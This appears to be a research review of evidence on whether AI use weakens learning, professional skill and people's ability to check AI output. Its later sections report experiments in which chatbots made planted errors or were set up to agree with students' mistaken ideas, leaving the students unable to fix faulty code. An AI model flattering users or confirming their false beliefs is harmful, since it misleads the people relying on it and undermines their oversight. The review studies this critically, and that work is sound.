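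On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.3 points lower than the late group. That could easily be chance (p = 0.13), but the result is also consistent with a loss of about five points. Everyone in the course could use other AI tools for homework, so the late group may also have practised with AI. The trial therefore compares students with and without GPTutor, which is a smaller difference than having AI or not.

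GPTutor had two parts, a chatbot and a proof reviewer. The chatbot had instructions to ask guiding questions and withhold answers, and it did so in all 80 sessions the researchers checked. The proof reviewer had no chat. Students had to submit their own attempts, and the tool highlighted the weak passages and commented on them.

Before the third midterm, all students had access to both the chatbot and the proof reviewer. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on that exam, even compared with others who had similar confidence in their ability and similar scores on the second midterm. An extra 100 messages was associated with a score about three points lower. Use of the proof reviewer had no clear relationship with exam scores.

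Chen and colleagues don't conclude that chatting harms learning and that feedback on an attempt does not, since struggling students may both turn to the chatbot and do badly on exams. One earlier exam and one survey can't fully capture who is struggling. If the chatbot did do harm, it wasn't because students copied its answers, since it didn't give any.

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried training students instead of restricting the AI. Two groups in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran practised with GPT-4o mini. One group could use it freely, while the other first learned to ask for reasoning before answers, take hints one step at a time and check its answers. A third group practised without AI, and all three took unaided quizzes.

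| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice assignment | 52 | 66 | 52 |
| Last quiz, without AI | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Final exam two weeks later, without AI | 56 | 56 | 70 |

Unrestricted users did best on the last practice assignment, and guided users did best on the quiz that followed. However, the differences in practice and final exam scores were not statistically significant, and these averages come from only 37 students. The researchers also balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random.

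The researchers also read the chat logs and regrouped students by what they had done. They moved two students with unrestricted access who had worked the way the training recommended into the guided group, and two who had ignored the training into the unrestricted group. They made these changes before looking at the results, but conscientious students tend to do well on quizzes anyway, so the changes probably favour guided use.

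If the two students who joined the guided group averaged 20 points higher on the last quiz than the two who left it, that swap alone would account for nearly seven of the 16 points between guided and unrestricted users, given groups of 12. The study is a reason to run a larger randomised trial, but it provides little evidence about how much guidance helps.

One smaller result goes against the worry that AI makes learners overconfident. On the last topic, students without AI overestimated their understanding by an average of 17 points compared with their quiz scores, while those with unrestricted AI underestimated theirs by 14. This result may not hold in a larger study, for the same reasons.

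UMass Amherst describes another small study, in an economics course, where 29 students used AI with guidance and disclosure rules and 28 had to work without it. The AI group was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores and final grades were no higher.

### Counting the studies

By late 2026, the economist Deming had sorted 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026). He counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. In January he had found only a few good studies, which suggested that AI without guidelines or guardrails harms learning. The newer studies made him more optimistic.

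Researchers may fail to publish results they don't like, which would distort any such count, so Deming looked separately at the 14 studies he could confirm were preregistered. Nine were positive, three mixed or null and two negative. The share of positive results was 64 percent, almost the same as the 65 percent in the full set, and he takes this as a sign that publication bias isn't serious. But nine out of 14 is compatible with a true share from about 35 to 87 percent, so the close match could be luck.

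Stanford University's AI Hub for Education was stricter about which studies it included. Its November 2026 review of AI in schools found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous review. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. The earlier review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found that AI improved students' work while they had access to it but had mixed effects on tests without it. Education Week reported that the November review found students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

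A count of studies doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose ten trials of guarded tutors each find a gain of 0.05 SD, and two trials of unrestricted chatbots each find a loss of 0.40 SD. Ten of the 12 trials favour AI, yet the average effect is slightly negative. Even that average would be of little use to a teacher, because it describes neither kind of tool.

A count also gives small studies the same weight as large ones. If an AI tool lowers scores by 0.20 SD, a trial with 50 students in each group will fail to detect the loss about five times in six. A reviewer would then count most such trials as null, and the harm would look rare.

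Pooling effect sizes solves these problems only if the studies measure the same thing. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools effects this way and reports no significant difference between short and long interventions. But if some of the studies let students use AI on the final test, the pooled figure mixes what students learned with the help they got from AI. Deming's 49 positive results don't refute the claim about delegation either, because many could come from tools that don't let students delegate their work.

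### What separates gains from losses

The trials differ in whether students could copy answers, whether they had to think before getting help, and what the comparison group was doing.

| Trial | What the AI gave students | What the comparison group did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solutions on request | Practised with books and notes | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Practised with books and notes | About equal |
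| Chen and colleagues | Hints, and comments on attempts | Did homework without GPTutor | No significant difference on exams |
| Google | Step-by-step guidance in class | Had ordinary lessons | 0.26 SD higher |

The chance to copy answers explains the losses best. The clearest classroom loss was among students who could get full solutions, and it largely disappeared with a tutor that gave only hints. Deming illustrates the temptation to copy with a Brown University course that banned AI, where students averaged 96 percent on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised final, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49 percent. The final may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure lost learning, but an unenforceable ban clearly doesn't prevent students from delegating work to AI.

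Copying can't explain all of the results. In the Munich programming trial, students with unrestricted ChatGPT showed no measurable loss, though the trial was small. Students who can copy may choose not to, and those who do copy may still learn something.

Deming advises students to do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor or critic. This makes sense, because a student who has tried a problem knows where she got stuck and can ask about that step. The proof reviewer was built on this idea, and using it was not associated with lower exam scores. However, none of these trials randomly assigned students to think before or after using the same AI. The Berlin experiment came close, and students who had to read alone first did no better than those who had the tutor from the start. But reading isn't the same as attempting a problem, so the advice remains largely untested.

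The size of the gains depends most on what the comparison group did. In Turkey, the control group solved problems like those on the exam, which is hard to improve on. Even students whose tutor more than doubled their practice scores only matched the control group on the exam. In Sierra Leone, the comparison group had an ordinary lesson, which may have included much less individual practice. A guarded tutor could therefore have the same effect on learning in both countries but look useless in Turkey and excellent in Sierra Leone.

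The harm from delegation also depends on what students would have done without AI. The control group in Turkey practised in supervised sessions. Homework is unsupervised, and some students would skip it even without AI, so the average loss of learning could be smaller. However, students can also delegate far more homework than they could delegate practice in four sessions.

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which made more mistakes in mathematics than the models students have in late 2026. A student who copies from a newer model gets better marks and sees fewer errors that might make her stop and think. The temptation to delegate has probably grown since 2023, though no trial has measured by how much.

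### Tests that come months later

A long trial does not necessarily test what students remember long afterwards. A test in the last week of a two-year trial measures two years of learning but almost no forgetting. The Tennessee schools used Khanmigo for two years, but the researchers measured progress term by term during that period. Another trial ran for five months in a high school Python course and ended with an unaided exam. As Contractor and Reyes explain, though, both groups had an AI tutor, and the trial tested only whether the tutor should adapt the order and difficulty of the problems to each student.

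Researchers who delayed testing waited a week or two. The students in the three-in-a-row experiment and Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates took their tests one week later, and the Tehran students had two weeks before their final exam. No trial described here tested students again several months after removing the AI.

Such tests are rare in the wider literature too. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined about 88 papers on LLM tutoring. Ten directly measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested delayed retention or whether people could apply what they had learned to new material. Many of the other papers are about building tutors and never set out to measure learning. With so few tests, the persistence link has almost no direct evidence from classrooms. The University of Maryland researchers also planned to monitor long-term learning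 in their trial, according to the university's call for instructors, *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*.

The trials provide even less evidence on the oversight link. None of them gave students faulty AI work and asked them to find the error. The closest measure is in the Tehran study, where the researchers coded whether students questioned the model's answers while practising. Students did so in only 41 percent of the guided group's chat records, even though that group had explicit training and weekly reminders to check the model. The figure for the unrestricted group was 30 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

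Bastani and colleagues cited the need to check AI's output as a reason to study learning, but their exam asked students to solve problems. Spotting a mistake in someone else's solution is a related skill, and a student who can't solve an equation will probably struggle to see where a chatbot went wrong. But an ordinary mathematics exam can't measure how closely the two skills are related.

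## Records and surveys of people who use AI routinely

Few trials run long enough to show how years of AI use affect someone's skills. School records, programmers' practice histories and hospital data cover months or years, and the people in them use AI however they like. But these people weren't assigned to use AI, so something else may explain a change in their skills. For example, a student who starts using AI in March may also have lost interest in school that month. The strength of each study's evidence depends on how well it can rule out such explanations.

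### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the secondary students in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of closed-book exam results, along with homework scores and the time between opening each assignment online and handing it in. In June 2025, the bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it, most often for mathematics and English.

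The study compares students who started using AI in a given month with students who never used it. Suppose those who started in March 2024 averaged 100 points in February and 85 in September, while the never-users went from 100 to 101. The starters lost 15 points and the never-users gained one, so the estimated effect of AI is −16 points. This method assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI, but the groups don't have to be equally good at school. Their scores did move in parallel before the starters took up AI, and their average exam scores differed by only about 0.2 percent.

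After about six months, the AI users scored 18 percent higher on homework and spent about 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20 percent lower on monthly exams.

### Twenty percent of what?

As in the Turkish trial, these percentages are relative to an average score, here that of students who weren't yet using AI. The 20 percent fall in exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which is very large for an education study. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

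The SD figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so these averages vary less between students than scores in one subject do, and the same fall amounts to more SDs. The fall in mathematics alone, 22 percent or 0.84 SD, is fairer to compare with other studies. It is still about four times the loss in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment.

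| Outcome | Which AI users | Change, as a share of the average score | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% | +1.9 |
| Monthly exams, all subjects | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% | −1.4 |
| Monthly exams, mathematics | 6 to 10 months after starting | −22% | −0.84 |
| High school entrance exam | Two years or more after starting | −24% | −1.5 |
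| College entrance exam | Two years or more after starting | −18% | −1.3 |

The falls of 18 and 24 percent in entrance exam scores apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years, but people often quote them without that condition. The World Bank omits it, and the essay *The 50 Percent Problem* at one point presents the figures as declines in overall student performance. Across all AI users, entrance exam scores were about 7 percent lower.

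The larger figures are also less reliable. Few students in the county used AI before 2024, so those who had used it for two years were unusually early users. Students sit an entrance exam at most twice, so Strömberg and colleagues couldn't check whether the two groups' exam scores had been moving in parallel beforehand.

### Students who finished too quickly

The losses occurred mainly among students who appear to have had AI do their homework. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest students without AI. These students got high homework scores and very low exam scores. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI.

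The losses also grew with use. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week scored about 5 percent lower on exams, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30 percent lower. The best third of students lost more (24 percent) than the weakest third (16 percent), possibly because they had been learning more from their homework.

Some commentators took the results for the slower students as evidence that AI is harmless, or even helpful, to anyone who keeps studying. *The 50 Percent Problem* argues that comparing students with equal homework time leaves out the main way AI did damage, which was by cutting that time. The objection is right about the average effect, because a school that hands out chatbots gives them to students who rush through homework as well as those who don't. The essay also cites Strömberg on an upward spike in exam scores among AI users with very long homework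 times, which came from only 20 students.

But the comparison at equal homework times suggests that delegating work to AI did the harm, rather than merely having access to it. Students chose how long to spend on their homework, though, and the slower ones may have had stricter parents or cared more about learning.

### What else could have lowered the scores

The main rival explanation is that something else both led students to use AI and hurt their exam results. The World Bank gives the example of parents who move away for work. A child left with grandparents may start using AI because nobody is there to help with homework, and may do worse at school because the parents are gone.

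Strömberg and colleagues answer the strong version of this objection well. If family crises often cut scores by a fifth, many students without AI should have had similar falls, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. But only five students without AI had a fall that large over six months. Smaller shocks could still explain some of the effect, as the World Bank accepts.

The start dates are less reliable. Students reported from memory when they had started using AI, up to two and a half years later. If they had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started to fall before the reported date, which didn't happen. But a student who blames AI for poor scores one spring might date her first use to just before that spring. AI would then look responsible, and her earlier scores wouldn't reveal the error. Teachers told students to look up their registration date in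 the app, which would prevent this error, but nobody verified that they did.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The students spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, about 6 percent of their 42 to 44 hours of study, yet they lost 20 percent on exams. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than listening in class, and that students who delegate weekend homework probably delegate other schoolwork too. Students who haven't understood last week's material may also learn less from this week's lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the loss is so large that the result should be replicated in a second county.

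Even so, if half the loss in mathematics were spurious, the rest would still be about 0.4 SD, which is large enough to matter. The pattern also matches the Turkish trial, where random assignment ruled out family troubles as the cause.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026), a US study of mathematics problems described by FutureEd, compares types of problem rather than users with non-users. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while graphing problems are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT came out, the share of word problems that students solved on supervised exams fell to about 60 percent. The odds of solving one fell by about 25 percent, which implies a starting share of roughly 67 percent. Performance on graphing problems didn't get worse, and on unsupervised tests students solved a larger share of word problems than before.

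If the pandemic or general distraction had weakened these students, their graphing should have suffered too. But the researchers couldn't observe whether anyone used AI, so their conclusion depends on nothing else having changed for word problems alone. The Chinese study has a different weakness, and together the two support the learning link more strongly than either does alone.

### Whether the students recovered

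The records provide a little evidence on the persistence link. On monthly exams, the estimated loss five months after students started using AI shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025. The loss shrank by about the same amount among students who had started in October 2022, even though they could go on using AI, so it did not shrink only because different students took up AI later. Teachers or students may have adapted, for instance by moving more practice into the classroom.

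The loss on entrance exams was larger for students who had used AI longer. These exams cover several years of material, while the monthly ones cover recent lessons. A student could therefore be learning this month's material better than she used to and still have a gap from the year before. That gap would be a problem if she later had to check work that draws on all of the material. The study didn't follow anyone who stopped using AI, so the records can't show how students do after they give it up.

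### Years of practice on a programming site

Records of competitive programmers cover a longer period and include something close to an unaided test. On the website Codeforces, anyone can practise programming puzzles and enter contests, which give each user a rating like a chess player's. Some users also reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three work under supervision and without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and matched some of them to the rosters of the ICPC and a similar olympiad for school students.

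Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution will often solve a problem on the first attempt. When the solution fails, they are less likely to fix it within half an hour, because they didn't write it. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into one measure: more first-attempt successes, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries.

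Among 5,283 users who never appeared on a contest roster, those with a more AI-like style improved less after ChatGPT came out. Each additional standard deviation (SD) of AI-like style was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6 percent of the average gain. Among 1,407 users who had been on a roster, style had no clear relationship with improvement. At the ICPC finals, among people who started competing after AI coding tools arrived, each SD of shift towards the AI-like style was associated with their teams solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

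Yao's explanation is that AI can replace practice or support it, and that both uses leave the same practice record. The qualifying rounds for the supervised contests keep out people who let AI replace their practice. Those who qualify used it to practise better, so among them AI use looks harmless or helpful. If this is right, it would also explain why studies of elite students so often disagree with studies of ordinary ones.

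The evidence for it is thin. The ICPC result for newer competitors comes from 67 people, each of whom shares a score with two teammates. Their trend narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055), and only the contrast with older competitors passes it (p = 0.028). The difference between rostered and other Codeforces users is also borderline (p = 0.048) and weakens under some definitions of an active user. Yao calls it suggestive.

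A more basic problem is that the measure may not detect AI use at all. The shift in style didn't begin when ChatGPT or the earlier coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. Users who joined before either release practised in much the same way as later users at the same stage of their careers. The shift was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI at the time was least likely to get the answer right on the first try. Careful programmers who test their code before submitting it would produce a similar pattern. Yao therefore describes the shift as a change in how people practised and doesn't attribute it to AI alone.

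Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so ratings may reflect some help from AI. If so, the users who delegated most could have used it to keep their ratings up, and the real gap in unaided skill would be wider than the 18-point difference suggests. This is therefore weak support for the learning link, though the setting would be very informative if somebody recorded who actually used AI.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

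The best-known evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the colon with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without these systems after becoming used to them.

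One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). Had the earlier rate continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

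Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, and the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. People with that much experience probably did not forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, particularly while still doing the procedure. A change in habits seems more likely. A doctor who has come to expect a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly when there isn't one. If so, the doctors could perhaps recover quickly, and the study would be evidence of reduced attention more than lost skill.

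Something other than AI might also explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists a general downward trend, seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients as possible causes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone. The change in patients is the most worrying of these causes, because once a centre has an AI system, somebody decides who gets examined with it. If staff steered patients with a higher risk of adenomas towards the AI, the rest would have had fewer adenomas to find, however carefully the doctors looked. The adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

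The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was steeper in centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a surprising sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but it may reflect chance, because a centre that has had a lucky three months will usually fall back afterwards, with or without AI. This effect can't easily explain why the average over all four centres fell, but it makes the difference between centres poor evidence about who is at risk.

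A comparison with centres that had no AI in the same months would have settled much of this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only this one study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. A follow-up from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was designed as a prospective study of doctors with different levels of experience. It counts colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least five millimetres, because the national quality registry already records those.

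The loss seems to have gone deeper among accountants in a 2023 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, which Yao cites. Staff at an accounting firm relied on automated software until their expertise eroded, although they were still accountable for the tasks it did. Bainbridge described the same problem outside office work. The study covers only one firm, and the software predates LLMs.

### People who learned the job with the tool

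Like most of the pilots, the Polish doctors had learned their skill before they relied on automation. Evidence on whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill has to come from people who trained with it from the beginning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with an AI detection system with doctors who had trained without one. Those who had trained with the AI did better when they later worked independently.

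The study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could produce this result. But such a tool could plausibly teach, because the trainee still has to steer the camera and examine the whole colon, and she gets immediate feedback each time the AI marks something she overlooked. An LLM that writes a student's program gives her no comparable feedback unless she has tried to write it first.

A study of call centre workers also suggests that people learn from using AI. Yao reports that when the workers' AI assistant went down, those who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Months of ordinary experience would also have made them faster, so this doesn't show how much the AI taught them, but it is evidence against the idea that they had become helpless without it.

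In older kinds of surgery, the surgeon often needs a trainee's help, and the trainee learns by giving it. With a robot, the surgeon can do nearly everything alone from a console. Beane found in 2019 that the approved ways of learning surgery had stopped working as a result, and that some trainees found unofficial ways to practise. Yao uses this as a precedent for AI. The robot made trainees unnecessary to the surgeon rather than doing their task for them, and the same could happen to junior programmers if senior programmers prefer to give small jobs to an agent.

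Which of these happens may depend on how much the person already knows. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, patent lawyers drafted with or without AI, and AI improved the drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group, while junior lawyers on average did not. The juniors who had used AI more often scored very well or very poorly than juniors who had drafted without it. According to Yao, the researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This split fits the school results, and an average effect of zero would have hidden it.

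### Looser code review, with and without agents

The link to oversight depends on how carefully people check AI's work, and software developers leave unusually good records of their checking. They propose each change in a pull request, which colleagues read and comment on before accepting it. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after AI agents began contributing to them.

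After the agents arrived, the developers reviewed code faster, wrote less detailed comments and approved more. Awan found that reviewing had loosened in the same way among 228 developers from projects with no agent activity, so the change can't be attributed to complacency from working with agents. The study of Polish doctors had no comparison group like this one, so we don't know whether its result would have held up against one.

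The changes that did set the first group apart were mostly good. Their pull request descriptions grew by 77 percent, and they did somewhat more testing. The longer descriptions may just mean that an AI wrote them, since LLMs are wordy and agents usually summarize what they have done. The increase in testing is more encouraging, and Awan found no sign that developers put less effort into writing code.

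This is good evidence against agents having a special effect on code review, but weaker evidence that AI in general leaves it unharmed. Many developers on a project without agents may still use chatbots and autocomplete, or trust a change more because they assume a colleague's AI has checked it. If all kinds of AI loosened reviewing equally in both groups, comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. Tighter deadlines could just as well explain looser reviewing in both. Review times also don't show whether the reviewer missed anything, because an expert can review a simple change quickly and correctly.

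### What people say about their own thinking

Surveys can cover people whose work leaves no such records. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use generative AI at work for a total of 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many also said their work had shifted from doing tasks to checking and combining the AI's output. The researchers cite Bainbridge's concern that judgement may weaken when people seldom exercise it.

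The link with self-confidence is relevant to oversight because people who know a subject may check more simply because they can. But people can be confident without being skilled, like the pilots who overrated their manual flying. Thinking less may not have been a mistake, either. It is sensible to trust an AI to reformat a list of addresses without thinking much about it. The survey didn't test anyone's skill, and it can't show whether the people who checked less also missed more errors.

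Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more scored much lower on critical thinking. The correlation was about −0.68, where −1 would mean that a person's AI use predicted their score exactly. Gerlich thinks cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid, explains the link. Younger people used AI more and scored lower.

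A correlation that strong between two loosely defined things is a reason to be suspicious of the measurements. People answered questions about their AI use and their habits of thought in one sitting, so someone who thinks of herself as careful and independent might report little AI use and a lot of careful thinking. The causation could also run the other way, because people who dislike effortful thinking have more reason to use AI. And Gerlich surveyed people only once, so the results can't establish whether anyone's thinking got worse.

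Anthropic asked its own staff more directly about supervising AI. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, so they spent a lot of time checking what it produced. Some worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check it, which the company called a paradox of supervision. One worried more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to do the work alone. Others did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

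This survey finding is close to the claim about learners, and it comes from people who supervise AI for a living. It shows that they are worried but doesn't establish that they have got worse. Employees of an AI company may overstate how useful its product is, or be more alert than most people to its risks. The survey also dates from August 2025, and engineers now hand over far more work to AI.

People are particularly unreliable at judging effects they can't see. Fortune reported that in an early trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers expected AI tools to speed them up but were slower with them. If they can misjudge how long a task took, they can surely misjudge what it taught them. So surveys are reliable on what people delegate, whether they usually check it and what they worry about, but are a poor guide to how much skill they have lost or never acquired.

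### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. It paid 57 experienced developers by the hour to work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was barred.

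This shows strong reliance on AI, but it isn't evidence of lost skill. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which by itself would put some people off. A developer who expects a job to take two hours with AI and 20 without it also has a good reason to avoid doing it by hand, even if she could do it well. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers in that position may still have the skill, but they may lose some of it after years without practice.

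The refusals are a problem for research on all three links. People who refuse to work without AI in a trial of unaided skill are probably the heaviest users, whose skills would be the most useful to measure. Any loss among the remaining volunteers would then understate the loss in the profession. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, which might bring some of the refusers back. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but expects even more people to decline under that design.

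## Tests of how well people catch AI errors

Awan's records of code review don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers have to identify the errors in AI output first, then give the output to people and see who catches them. If people who know the subject catch clearly more errors, the link between knowing a subject and being able to oversee AI holds.

### Directing an AI without seeing its code

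Knowledge of programming seems to help even people who never look at the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested 100 students in Zurich who had taken an introductory computer science course and had used LLMs for programming. The students described small web applications to an LLM, tried out what it built and asked for changes, which is known as vibe coding. One task was to copy a sample application, another was to add a feature, and a third needed long, detailed instructions. A researcher graded the results without knowing whose they were.

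Students who scored higher on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did students who wrote better essays (0.29). The researchers also measured general reasoning ability, since it could explain both results. When they held it constant, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the writing correlation was no longer statistically significant.

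The computer science test accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in results. That is still notable, because the students couldn't read or edit the code. Knowing how programs work may have helped them ask for the right thing or guess what had gone wrong. But students who do well in computer science may also be more persistent, and the study can't rule out persistence as the explanation.

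This mostly tested how well students could direct an AI. Checking the result was easy because they could click through a working sample and see whether their own version had the same features. A program that silently drops the last record of every file would have looked fine on screen. Competence may well matter more for catching errors like this, which requires reading the code or thinking of the right test.

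Students who used LLMs more often did worse on the tasks (a correlation of −0.26), which surprised Thorgeirsson and colleagues. Scores on the computer science test did not correlate with LLM use, so the result is not evidence that heavy use weakened students' computer science. Heavier users did write weaker essays, which may partly explain the result. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of delegation, because a student who asks for explanations every day counts as a heavy user.

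### Learners with a faulty tutor

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it. Learners still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

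Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them. But those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none. If most had recognized the errors, the gap would have been much smaller.

Interviews and surveys suggested why they didn't. Some learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This habit is reasonable for a statistician, but a beginner knows little that a wrong answer could conflict with. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. In a follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers add that learners can be overloaded or more interested in finishing the task.

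These explanations fit the link between domain competence and oversight well, although the data support it less directly. Errors lowered practice scores more among people with less prior knowledge of statistics. But the groups that Stevens News describes as less likely to report errors are people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers. So skill at using AI may matter for noticing errors, as well as domain competence. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

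Real AI tutors make mistakes less often than this one did. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of LLM feedback that 70 students received on a mock statistics exam. About 7 percent contained errors, even though the LLM had the correct answers, and some of these could have given students misconceptions without their noticing.

Missed errors don't always reduce learning. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on mathematics problems or feedback that contained errors never, half the time or every time. Learners found the feedback less useful when it contained more errors, so they must have noticed some of them, but their learning gains didn't show the same decline. Perhaps people who could already do much of the mathematics ignored bad feedback.

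Learners may also check less as they work through an assignment. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students copied the LLM's answers more often in later problems, and a group of frequent copiers accounted for most of the increase. The LLM made more mistakes in game theory than in Python, and students sometimes gave its wrong game theory answers as their final answers.

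### A chatbot that agrees with the user

An LLM can also mislead people by agreeing with what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to sort data into two classes and contained four planted errors. Students worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to affirm their ideas, even wrong ones, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

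Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in the model's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with the agreeable one. They asked a similar number of mistaken questions with each chatbot and relied on the advice about equally often, so the difference came from the chatbots' answers. Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some blamed their own questions for the poor results.

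One student proposed a mistaken idea, received code that implemented it, and spent several rounds trying to get the irrelevant code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Another student ignored a correct warning from the other chatbot, sure that a model with only six input variables couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere).

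Sycophancy is a particular problem for oversight because the AI's errors match the reviewer's own. If she wrongly believes a change is safe and the AI agrees, nothing she knows will alert her. Competence would help mainly because she would have fewer false beliefs for the AI to confirm.

The experiment doesn't test this, because it included no experts. Among the 24 students, those who knew more machine learning were not significantly more likely to notice the sycophancy, but a study this small could detect only a very strong relationship. Bo and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of frequent LLM users, the opposite of what one might expect from the Zurich study. They had instructed this chatbot never to contradict anyone, so an ordinary chatbot would probably do less harm than it did.

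### Why a debugging quiz is easier than oversight

People do much better when asked directly whether an AI's answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to mechanics and electromagnetism problems. Two were wrong, and students rejected these 92 percent of the time.

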